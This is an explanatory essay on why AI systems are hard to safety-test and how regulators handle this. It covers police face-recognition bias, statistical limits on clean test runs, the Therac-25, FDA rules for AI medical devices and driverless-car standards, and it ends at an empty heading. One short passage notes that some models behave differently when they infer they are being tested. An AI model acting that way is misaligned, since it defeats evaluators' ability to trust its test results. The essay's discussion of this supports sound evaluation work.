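British police use face recognition to compare pictures of suspects with about 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software with pictures of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 photographs. The laboratory ran searches for people who were not in the database, so that any match was false. At one match threshold, the software returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate for Black women was 9.9%. At a stricter threshold, the software returned no false matches, but it found the right person in only 91.9% of searches for people who were in the database, down from 99.9% with no threshold.

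*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024. They ordered a stricter setting, then reversed the order a month later, after forces complained that the share of searches producing possible matches had dropped from 56% to 14%. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, did not learn of the bias until late 2025. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this "disappointing", given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police.

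The police faced a dilemma, because some of the lost matches would have led to criminals. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) adds that trained officers check every match before anyone acts on it, and that the government has bought a replacement for the software. The software's maker told Biometric Update that later versions had much less bias. But the laboratory had found the hazard with a suitably diverse test, so a more diverse team wasn't needed to find it. The people in charge decided that the leads mattered more than the hazard.

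Inside companies, a warning may never reach the people in charge. The management scholar Amy Edmondson calls a team psychologically safe if its members can admit mistakes and raise concerns without fear of punishment or humiliation. In a study of hospital units published in 1996, she found that the best-run teams had higher recorded rates of medication errors, contrary to her expectation, apparently because their nurses were more willing to report mistakes. In 1999 she studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company and found that the psychologically safer ones discussed errors and asked for feedback more.

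Kroll and colleagues warn that differences within a team can cause friction, which makes people less likely to speak up. A company could hire someone who notices what everyone else misses and then lose the benefit because that person is junior, outnumbered and afraid of seeming difficult. Kroll and colleagues also concede that research on diverse groups has mostly measured productivity and profit, and that the link between diversity and safety needs more study.

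An appointed devil's advocate helps little when colleagues know the dissent is only a role. The premortem is a better-designed exercise, in which everyone imagines the project has already failed and writes down why. Because the whole team has to find fault, nobody stands out for doing so.

Even sincere critics need some power over the decision if they are to prevent harm. Engineers warned repeatedly against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather, but managers launched it anyway. An organisation can agree beforehand which concerns will be decisive, as the internet firms did with their error budgets. For the police software, that would have meant setting a maximum false-match rate for every group before the test. Forces that wanted more leads would then have had to ask openly for permission to exceed it.

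## What makes AI systems harder to test than earlier products?

A limit on false matches, like the one the police could have set, is useful only if someone can measure the false-match rate. The National Physical Laboratory could measure it because a match is either right or wrong and the laboratory knew who was in every picture. Most of what a chatbot does is harder to score, and several other features of AI systems make good test results harder to trust.

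### No complete specification

A kettle's designer can list nearly everything it must do, and an inspector can check the kettle against that list. Developers train AI models on examples largely because nobody knows how to write such a list for the task. A standard for a chatbot can list some answers it must never give, but can't define the right answer to every question, so a chatbot can pass every test in the standard and still be dangerous.

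Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 answers from each language model to the same 90 prompts and scored them in three ways. The narrowest definition of failure counted only harmful answers, a broader one added failures to refuse, and the broadest added gibberish. OpenAI's GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time. Google's Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse 14.14% of the time, much more often than GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS would therefore do better under a standard that measures refusals, and Gemma under one that measures coherence.

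Specifications for older products have gaps too. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that no recorded commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178, aviation's main software standard. The two 737 MAX crashes are consistent with this because the specification itself was wrong. MCAS did what Boeing had specified when it pushed the nose down on a false reading. Medicines have no specification for what they must do in every patient's body. Regulators instead ask whether the benefits outweigh the harms across a trial, and they could ask the same about a chatbot.

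### No single intended use

A test result applies only to conditions like those of the test, and people testing a general-purpose model have to guess what users will ask it.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 questions from real chatbot users. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the users' questions. Finding no failures on such a set doesn't establish an upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use, unless the tester has reason to think the test prompts resemble ordinary ones. The sets may still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

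Drug regulators partly address this problem by approving a medicine for particular uses. Doctors may prescribe it for other uses, but the company may not advertise them. An AI regulator could likewise certify a model for one use, such as reading chest X-rays. This would work less well for a chatbot, because people might use it mostly for things it wasn't certified to do.

### How many clean tests are enough?

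Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it. If a tester runs *n* independent trials that represent real use, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is close to −ln(0.05)/*n*, which is 2.996/*n*, or about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact number of trials for the first three rows below. The last column assumes a billion uses a day.

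| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 100 million |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 3 billion | 1 |

A billion uses a day is realistic, since OpenAI said in 2025 that ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 billion prompts a day. A thousand daily failures would be tolerable if each gave a user a wrong date, but not if each told a suicidal user how to die.

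Kaur applies the same rule to existing safety tests. AdvBench has 520 prompts, so a model that gives no harmful answers to them has a failure rate below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A model with a true rate of 1 in 100 would have only a 0.5% chance of a clean result, but one with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a 59% chance. Tests of this size can rule out common harms but are nearly useless for rare ones. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean trials.

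Even these figures are optimistic, because test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one version will probably handle the rest. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 prompts are then equivalent to roughly 150 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 2%.

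If customers use an AI system a billion times a day, they carry out three million trials in just over four minutes. Monitoring after release can therefore detect failures far too rare for any laboratory to find, provided that somebody recognises and reports them. However, these failures happen to real people.

### Updates and changes of use

The rule of three applies only to the version that was tested. If a company runs three million trials without a failure and then retrains its model, it has to start counting again from zero unless it has evidence that the update didn't change the relevant behaviour. OpenAI's sycophantic update changed how ChatGPT responded to users within days, under the same product name.

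A change of use has the same effect even if the model doesn't change. For example, a model might fail on one in a million questions from adults but one in 100 from toddlers. Its maker tests it on adults, correctly reports the lower rate, and then sells it inside toys as well. If toddlers ask a tenth of all questions, the overall failure rate rises to about one in 1,000, a thousand times the certified rate.

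Even minor changes to the wording or layout of a harmful request can affect whether a model refuses it. Levy and Perl cite earlier work, co-written by Perl, in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying 5–20% of the time after such changes.

Aircraft also change after certification. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the FAA's 2024 guidance on aircraft system safety, tells makers to assess how each modification affects the existing safety assessment. The result may be a short statement that the old analysis still applies or a plan for new work. Engineers can manage this because they can usually tell which systems a modification affects. But retraining can alter numbers throughout an AI model, so developers can't safely limit their new tests to one part of its behaviour. However, they can automate the tests and rerun them on every version, which is much cheaper than crash-testing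 another car. A standard could require this and forbid updates between rounds of tests.

### Causes that are hard to trace

Investigators at Brockton could examine the torn seam, and the writers of the boiler code could then restrict seams of that kind. When a model gives a dangerous answer, the cause is spread across a very large set of numbers. *Is product safety compatible with complex, artificial intelligence?*, published in 2021 by KAN, a German commission on workplace safety standards, says designers of the more complex systems could not satisfactorily explain how those systems behaved, even after the event. Researchers can now trace parts of what happens inside a model, but not well enough to certify a product that way.

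KAN's example is a machine whose control system uses machine learning to keep people away from moving parts. Under European rules, the manufacturer should remove hazards through design where possible, then add guards, and finally warn users about any remaining risks. To do this, the manufacturer must be able to assess the risks. If the system fails, its developers can retrain it until it handles that situation correctly, but they may not be able to show that they have removed the cause. A slightly different situation could set off the same failure. Similarly, standard-writers can add a test for the failure they saw, but they can't ban the design fault behind it.

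Medicine has long managed without complete explanations. Doctors linked thalidomide to birth defects in 1961, but researchers did not identify the protein through which it causes them until 2010. The link was enough to justify taking the drug off the market. Knowing the cause matters more when a maker wants to repair a product and keep selling it, as AI developers usually do.

### Users who try to make it fail

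The rule of three assumes that failures occur at random, but attackers look for them on purpose. A failure that would occur once in a billion ordinary conversations can occur every time someone types the right words. The FAA's guidance excludes sabotage from the external events that a safety analysis must cover. Anyone certifying a chatbot has to consider deliberate misuse, because many of the harms that people fear most involve users who want the harmful answer.

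Some consumer standards test products against people who try to defeat them. Under American rules for child-resistant medicine packaging, children of about four try to open the package for ten minutes, with a demonstration halfway through, and at least 80% must fail to open it. Safes are rated by how many minutes they resist a skilled attacker with specified tools. A standard for AI could similarly state how long a model must withstand attacks by experts with a given budget. But a burglar has to break into each safe separately, whereas a successful prompt posted online can work on every copy of the model.

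Expert attacks can also be much more informative than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur describes a hypothetical attack campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones. In Kaur's example of a rare harm, one failed campaign would provide as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts that produce no harmful response. Testers have to count a hundred messages as one trial if the expert based each message on the last answer. They also have to measure the 90% figure by attacking a model they know to be unsafe. Laboratories often build such models, but Kaur found that they almost never report the results of attacking them.

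### Models that recognise a test

Kaur notes that some models can behave differently when they infer that someone is testing them. When this happens, a clean result is weaker evidence than the formula implies, because the trials no longer represent real use. Adding more trials of the same kind doesn't help, since they may show only how the model behaves when it recognises a test.

An AI model might learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it, and there might be no separate piece of code for investigators to find. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted, but its engineers had written that software deliberately and investigators could find it in the code. European regulators later added emissions tests on public roads. AI regulators could do something similar by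 drawing test cases from real use and monitoring systems after release.

Developers can also distort a test's results by working towards it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which companies chose where to invest partly based on published scores. Keeping the test questions secret brought most scores closer to users' satisfaction but pushed a few further away. The simulation can't show how real companies behave, but it is a reason not to assume that secrecy solves the problem.

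### How aviation gets to one in a billion

Aviation limits the probability of each type of catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour, which is too low for any laboratory to check by trial and error. Demonstrating it for one type would take, by the rule of three, three billion hours of flight tests without that failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

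The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to show compliance by analysing the design, and to add ground, flight or simulator tests where the analysis needs support. Engineers work out which combinations of faults could destroy the aircraft and estimate the probability of each fault separately. In one example from the guidance, a backup has a hidden fault one-thousandth of the time, and the part it backs up fails once in a million flight hours. The chance of both together is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000, or one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can realistically gather evidence for each number, even though nobody could test the combination for long enough.

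The FAA requires more than a low calculated failure rate. It does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however unlikely, and a calculated rate of one in a billion isn't enough if experience shows the failure can happen. The agency also accepts that complex systems may be impossible to test exhaustively, so for these it allows "development assurance", a process standard under which the maker checks requirements, design and code at each stage.

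Manufacturers can multiply the failure probabilities of two parts only if the faults are independent, so they must also look for common causes, such as a fire that could reach both parts. This is the main obstacle to using the method for AI. Suppose a chatbot has two safety filters, each of which misses one dangerous request in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss one request in a million. Without evidence of independence, the bounds in *R-BED* show only that the rate at which both miss is between zero and one in 1,000. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) gives a similar result for systems that fail only when every component fails. If the components' failures may depend on each other in any way, testing them separately gives no better guarantee than testing the whole system. Since language models from different companies often make the same mistakes, a second filter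 may add much less safety than its own test results suggest.

### Driverless cars and the 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The American road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death (roughly 3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸). A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

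That is the minimum, because it assumes a perfect record. To estimate a similar death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to be involved in about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving could not settle the question before the cars went on sale. They called for other testing methods and for regulations designed to change as evidence arrived.

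Ten years later, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has driven almost that far, but with paying passengers on public roads. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the company had reached 271 million driverless miles by September. *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026) reports that it adds about 50 million miles a quarter.

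Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes, so passing 275 million miles will not complete the proof. In one crash, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo. If a regulator counted one death against the fleet, the distance needed would rise to about 435 million miles, or to about 580 million for two deaths. Waymo has also changed its software repeatedly, so the total is better evidence about the company's methods over several years than about the version now on the road.

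Less severe crashes are common enough to measure much sooner. In an independent study of about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 200, a difference too large to be due to chance. This is encouraging about deaths too, but doesn't prove they are rarer, since a system might avoid most small collisions and still make an occasional fatal mistake.

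### A certificate based on sampling

Levy and Perl propose a way to certify AI systems without looking inside them. They point out that the main regulatory frameworks for AI call for developers to keep risk acceptable but don't set a numerical limit. Their scheme has two stages, and different people are responsible for each.

In the first stage, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate, *δ*, and the range of conditions in which the system must meet it, *ε*. For a camera that detects pedestrians, the conditions might include glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise. Levy and Perl compare choosing *δ* to setting a speed limit, which accepts some deaths in exchange for faster travel. Engineers can advise on *δ* but should not choose it, and the authority has to publish it before testing begins.

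The second stage uses two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA:

1. The tester takes an input that the system classifies correctly, such as a picture of a pedestrian, and makes many random variations of it within *ε*.
2. For each variation, the tester records the system's highest confidence in any wrong answer.
3. The tester checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and, if they don't, tries to transform them so that they do.
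4. From the fitted curve, the tester calculates how often a wrong answer would win.
5. The tester repeats this for many inputs, averages the results and adds a margin of error. The system passes if the total is no higher than *δ*.

The fourth step is meant to get around the rule of three by using the near misses to estimate the frequency of failures that the tester may never have seen. If the scores follow the curve, this takes far fewer trials. But a rare failure lies in the far tail of the curve, where there are few or no data to show whether the curve fits.

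The method has done well in small trials. On a network of 300 artificial neurons, it came within 1% of the exact figure in under 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours. This is good evidence that the method works for moderate failure rates, but not that it can distinguish one in a million from one in a billion. The method is also less suited to language models. When testers introduced random typing errors, the scores often failed the check for normality. The estimates in one such experiment were still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth, but the formal guarantee holds only when the scores are normally distributed.

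Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with an automatic braking system and borrow aviation's failure limit of one in a billion per hour. They did not test a real system, and their own margin of error makes that limit unreachable. They calculate the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, which in its standard form requires *n* = ln(1/*α*)/(2*t*²) inputs for a margin of *t* and an error probability of *α*. For a margin of one in a billion with 99% confidence, *n* is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. At a billion pictures a second, the test would take 73 years. A margin of one in 100 requires only about 23,000 pictures, so the scheme looks practical only for failures that society can tolerate fairly often, which excludes catastrophic ones.

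The certificate is also valid only if the sample is representative and nobody is attacking the system. It does not cover conditions outside *ε*, and it lapses when the developer materially updates the system or its use changes, although repeating an automated test takes fairly little effort. The first stage may be the more valuable one, because requiring an authority to publish an acceptable failure rate would make the trade-off visible, whichever statistical method the testers then used.

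### Are these problems really new?

Many safety engineers would say these difficulties aren't special to AI, and Kroll and colleagues also see no reason to treat AI as an exception. The FAA certifies software that nobody can test exhaustively, and drug regulators approve chemicals whose effects nobody can fully predict or explain. KAN adds that the nuclear and aerospace industries have long relied on structured arguments from strong but circumstantial evidence. But it has reservations about using such arguments for AI, because they judge safety mainly by how the maker worked, and someone would first have to show that the list of things to check is complete and reliable.

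Drug approval is the best precedent, because regulators don't need to rule out very rare harms before a drug goes on sale. If 3,000 patients take a drug in trials and none suffers liver failure, the rule of three shows only that the risk is below about 1 in 1,000. Regulators may still approve the drug if the benefits justify it, and then watch for rarer harms among the people who take it. Kaur also concludes from medicine that a trial supports a claim in proportion to its size. On this view, a chatbot's maker should state the upper limit on risk that its tests support, and the regulator should decide whether that limit is low enough for the proposed use.

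This argument rebuts the claim that AI is too strange to regulate, but it is a weaker case for copying an existing regulatory system whole, because aviation and medicine each make up for weak testing in a way that AI developers mostly can't. Aircraft makers can't test for long enough, but they understand their designs well enough to calculate what they can't observe. Drug companies often don't understand how a drug works, but the drug stays the same for decades, so evidence about it accumulates. Developers of the most capable AI models currently have neither advantage, since they can't derive a model's behaviour from its design and they replace it every few months. As Hatz argues about nuclear comparisons, finding out why a policy won't transfer can itself be useful.

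Stability is the easier of the two to provide. A regulator could require a hospital to keep its diagnostic program on one tested version for a year, so that all the evidence from that year applied to the same product. The hospital would wait longer for improvements, and the rule would need an exception for urgent security repairs.

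## What happens when AI goes into products that are already regulated?

Medical-device law already limits how makers can change a diagnostic program that hospitals are using, and vehicle law provides for crash reports and recalls. An AI company that enters either market has to meet rules that legislators wrote for other products. Regulators learned from a 1980s radiation machine, which contained no AI, how badly such rules can fit software.

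### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine for cancer, made by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Hospitals in Canada and the United States installed eleven of them. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation, and at least three died from the effects.

The Therac-25 had two modes, as Leveson explains in *Medical Devices*. For shallow tumours it fired electrons, which magnets spread into a safe beam. For deeper ones it used about 100 times the current and put two things in the beam's path, a target that turned the electrons into X-rays and a filter that evened them out. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. If the machine used the X-ray current with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient would receive an enormous dose. AECL's previous model had mechanical interlocks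 and separate protective circuits to prevent this. For the Therac-25, AECL relied largely on software checks, and it reused code from older machines.

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what went wrong at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The program was running several tasks at once. One had already read the mode as X-ray and missed the correction during the about eight seconds it took to set the magnets. Another read the corrected entry and turned the turntable to the electron position, and the program did not check that the two settings agreed.

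The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. It also wrongly showed that the patient had received too little radiation, because the beam had overwhelmed its sensors. The operator was used to harmless stoppages and pressed the key to continue. The beam hit the patient again as he tried to get off the table. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, compared with the 180 his doctor had prescribed. The patient died five months after the accident.

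AECL had received several warnings by then. The first injured patient had sued the company in October 1985, according to SEBoK's *Medical Radiation*, an entry in a systems-engineering encyclopedia. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a switch, though its engineers could not show that it was faulty. The company changed the design and claimed this made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Less than a month before the accident in Tyler, AECL replied to a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that had asked about a patient's strange burns. The reply gave two pages of reasons why the machine could not have caused them, and said the company knew of no similar cases.

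AECL's engineers spent a day testing the Tyler machine and could not reproduce the malfunction. The hospital put it back into use on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could trigger the fault at will by typing fast. AECL's engineer had typed too slowly to reproduce it.

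The harm from the Therac-25 was largely foreseeable, but AECL had not examined the risk. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. The older Therac-20 was later found to have the same fault, but its protective circuits stopped the beam, so the fault only blew fuses whenever new students practised on the machine in Chicago. The fault was lethal in the Therac-25, which lacked those circuits, so a regulator could not have judged the code safe or unsafe without considering the machine it ran on.

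In January 1987 a different software fault caused another overdose in Yakima, and the patient died that April. The program skipped its check of the turntable whenever a counter was at zero. The counter could not go above 255, so it rolled over to zero on every 256th pass. The FDA then declared the machine defective and asked AECL to tell hospitals to stop routine treatment. A senior FDA official wrote that the agency could not possibly find every way the software might fail. The agency therefore insisted on hardware protection as well as corrected code. The final design included a circuit that cut off the beam after one dangerous pulse, even if the software failed.

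American rules at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report injuries to the FDA. Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990, and in 1991 the FDA issued guidance for its staff on reviewing computer-controlled devices. The main international standard for medical software, a process standard called IEC 62304, followed in 2006. Makers put their software in class A if a failure could cause no injury, B if it could cause minor injury, and C if it could cause serious injury or death. Higher classes require more design work, testing and records. Makers must assume that the software will fail when they choose a class, so they can't justify a lower one with an estimate like AECL's one in 100 billion.

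*The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017), written thirty years after the accidents, called the FDA's first response impressive but its follow-through weak. It argued that nearly all standards for safety-critical software check whether the code meets its specification, whereas most accidents come from a bad specification. The 737 MAX is more typical of this than the Therac-25, which had coding errors. Leveson's criticism applies more strongly to machine learning, where developers have no complete specification to check the code against.

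### How an AI device reaches American patients

The FDA regulates software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device, which depends mainly on what the maker intends it to do. A program intended to find collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, for example, is a device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), most AI devices fall into Class II, the middle of three risk classes.

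The usual route for Class II devices is 510(k), in which the maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale in its intended use, technology and test performance. A novel device of low or moderate risk can go through De Novo review instead. Only Class III, for high-risk devices, requires full pre-market approval with clinical evidence, which is what people tend to imagine when they hear that the FDA has allowed a device onto the market.

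The FDA's list of authorised AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). None of them used generative AI. Of the 1,247 devices listed in July 2025, 96% had come through 510(k), which requires a device to be substantially equivalent to one already legally marketed, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. Equivalence is a reasonable test for a new model of a well-understood thermometer, but for AI it can mean comparing a program with an earlier one that had little clinical evidence of its own.

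### Approving the changes in advance

The FDA reviews a device as submitted and expects it to stay much the same. A maker that changes a device significantly usually has to submit it again, which suits a hip joint better than an AI model that its developers could improve every month. In 2019 the agency proposed a way around this, called a predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote it into law in 2022, and in August 2025 the agency issued final guidance for AI, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

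Under a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes its future changes in the original application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The plan has three parts, which Vecchione lists in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. For the collapsed-lung program, they might look like this:

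1. **The changes.** The maker will retrain the program on images from two more brands of X-ray machine.
2. **The method.** It will test each new version on images that it has kept out of training. The new version must find at least as many collapsed lungs as the old one, with no more false alarms, on every brand and for both men and women.
3. **The effects.** The maker explains what could go wrong, for example that the program might get better on the new machines and worse on the old ones, and how its tests would reveal this.

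Under the plan, the maker can't release a version that fails the tests. The maker also can't use the plan to start selling the program for children or for pneumonia, because that would change the program's intended use.

This is the best existing answer to the problem that test results apply only to the version tested. The regulator approves a test that every later version must pass, so the maker can improve the model without losing its authorisation. But the maker runs the tests itself, and if it reuses the same images for each version, its developers will gradually learn what passes. A plan also covers only changes that somebody anticipated.

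### Looser rules before sale

The FDA has mostly moved towards fewer checks before sale. In January 2026 it revised its guidance on wellness products and on software that helps doctors make decisions, a change the Congressional Research Service describes as somewhat deregulatory. But the FDA's cybersecurity requirements have become stricter, with new guidance in February. Congress has asked the FDA to report on whether it needs more power to monitor AI devices after sale.

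Generative AI is the hardest case, because when a program can answer any medical question, there is no obvious older device to compare it with. In March 2026 the FDA gave a "breakthrough" designation to one such product, which RecovryAI made for patients to use themselves. The designation speeds up review but does not authorise sale. In August the FDA published a discussion paper on how to regulate these products. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* describes the FDA's proposed "competency assessment", which is more like licensing a doctor than approving a scanner. The program would first take benchmark tests, and then its performance would be confirmed in a clinic.

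In September, Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) reported that the government was allowing medical AI to be used on patients first and proven safe later. If so, this is the reverse of the order Congress chose for drugs in 1938. It could still be sensible for a small, closely watched group of patients, as in a drug trial, but only if surveillance catches faults quickly.

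### What recalls reveal about missing evidence

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and clearance period.

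Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and found a similar pattern in the raw figures:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The pattern became much weaker when Ren and colleagues accounted for other features. Devices with no information about a study had 1.39 times the hazard of recall, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference. Whether the device included hardware mattered more. Makers of combined hardware and software recalled 12.1% of their devices, against 2.1% for makers of standalone software. Some of these recalls probably concerned the machine around the AI and had little to do with the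 model.

The two teams also worked from much the same FDA list, so Ren and colleagues' result is not an independent check on Lee's. Recalls also depend on somebody noticing a fault. Lee and colleagues found that companies listed on a stock exchange made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest this is because investors push for early launches. A more mundane explanation is that these companies sell more units, so more doctors can find the faults. The evidence fits the idea that untested devices fail more often, but it's too weak to show by how much.

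More direct evidence that devices help patients is scarce. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found a reported clinical performance study for about half of the devices. Most of these studies used existing data, and only 2% were randomised trials. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) found registered trials for 34 devices, and only three of those trials measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or quality of life.

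Three is probably an undercount. The team found trials through links on the FDA's own summary pages and used an automated search for publications, so it could have missed trials run later or abroad. In radiology, which accounts for 1,059 of the devices, it found only three registered trials, yet one Swedish trial of AI in breast screening enrolled more than 100,000 women. Even if the true number were ten times higher, it would be about 2% of the devices.

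Abulibdeh and colleagues also cite a program for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that the software company Epic supplied to American hospitals. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. The program had no FDA clearance when researchers tested it, although Abulibdeh and colleagues present it as an example of what happens when cleared devices lack evidence. It is a better reason to worry about software that falls outside the definition of a device, and the January 2026 guidance leaves more software outside that definition.

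### One hazard under three vehicle standards

Developers of driverless cars mostly work with three standards, none of which US federal law requires. The differences between them are easiest to see with a single hazard, such as a car driving past a stopped school bus while a child is crossing the road.

ISO 26262 deals with faults, meaning parts or code that don't work as designed. For instance, a damaged memory chip might corrupt the camera image so that the program doesn't detect the bus. Engineers rate the hazard's severity, controllability and exposure. Severity gets the highest rating because the child could die, and controllability gets the worst rating because nobody in the car can brake. Exposure depends on how often the car meets school buses. If that is less than 1% of its driving time, the standard's table gives the hazard a level of B, and if it is between 1% and 10%, the level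 is C. Higher levels, up to D, require more rigorous engineering. One resulting requirement might be a second processor that checks the first and keeps the car stopped if their outputs differ.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault. For example, low sun may wash out a bus's flashing lights, or the software may treat a bus on the far side of a wide road as irrelevant. The standard calls such circumstances triggering conditions. Engineers must list the ones they know, test the car against them, and then search for unknown ones through simulation and driving on real roads. They finish when they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. This standard fits machine learning best, because a model can misread a scene even when it works as designed.

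UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, applies to the whole operation. The company writes a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough, with evidence for each claim, and an independent assessor checks it. The case has to cover people as well as machines, including any remote staff who advise the car. It also has to name measurements that would show if the argument is wrong. For the school bus, the company might claim that its cars illegally pass fewer than one stopped bus in 10,000, and it would then have to count the illegal passes. UL 4600 doesn't set that limit, so the company chooses it.

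A company could follow all three standards and still release a car that passes school buses. The standards cover how engineers should look for the problem, but none includes a driving test. The United States has no federal driving test for computers either. US carmakers certify their own vehicles against standards for features such as brakes and airbags, so the authorities depend heavily on reports they receive after the cars are on the road.

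### Crash reports and software recalls

Since 2021, an order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. Under a 2025 revision, they must report the most serious crashes, such as those in which someone dies or a car hits a pedestrian, within five days, and lesser ones monthly. The order covers only crashes, so companies don't have to report a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

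Companies rarely disclose more than they must. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve employees of driverless-car companies who worked with records of crashes and near-crashes. The employees saw the knowledge in these records as a competitive advantage, partly because good data about rare dangers are expensive to collect and reveal how a company trains its models. Twelve people can't represent an industry, but their reasoning makes commercial sense. In aviation, by contrast, airlines and manufacturers learn from one another's accidents.

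NHTSA can't approve a driverless system before sale, but it can order a recall. A maker that finds a safety defect must notify the agency within five working days and repair the vehicles free of charge. A robotaxi company owns its whole fleet and can update the software over the air, so it has often repaired every car by the time it files the recall. The filing still creates a public record of what failed and gives the agency a commitment it can hold the company to.

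### Waymo and the school buses

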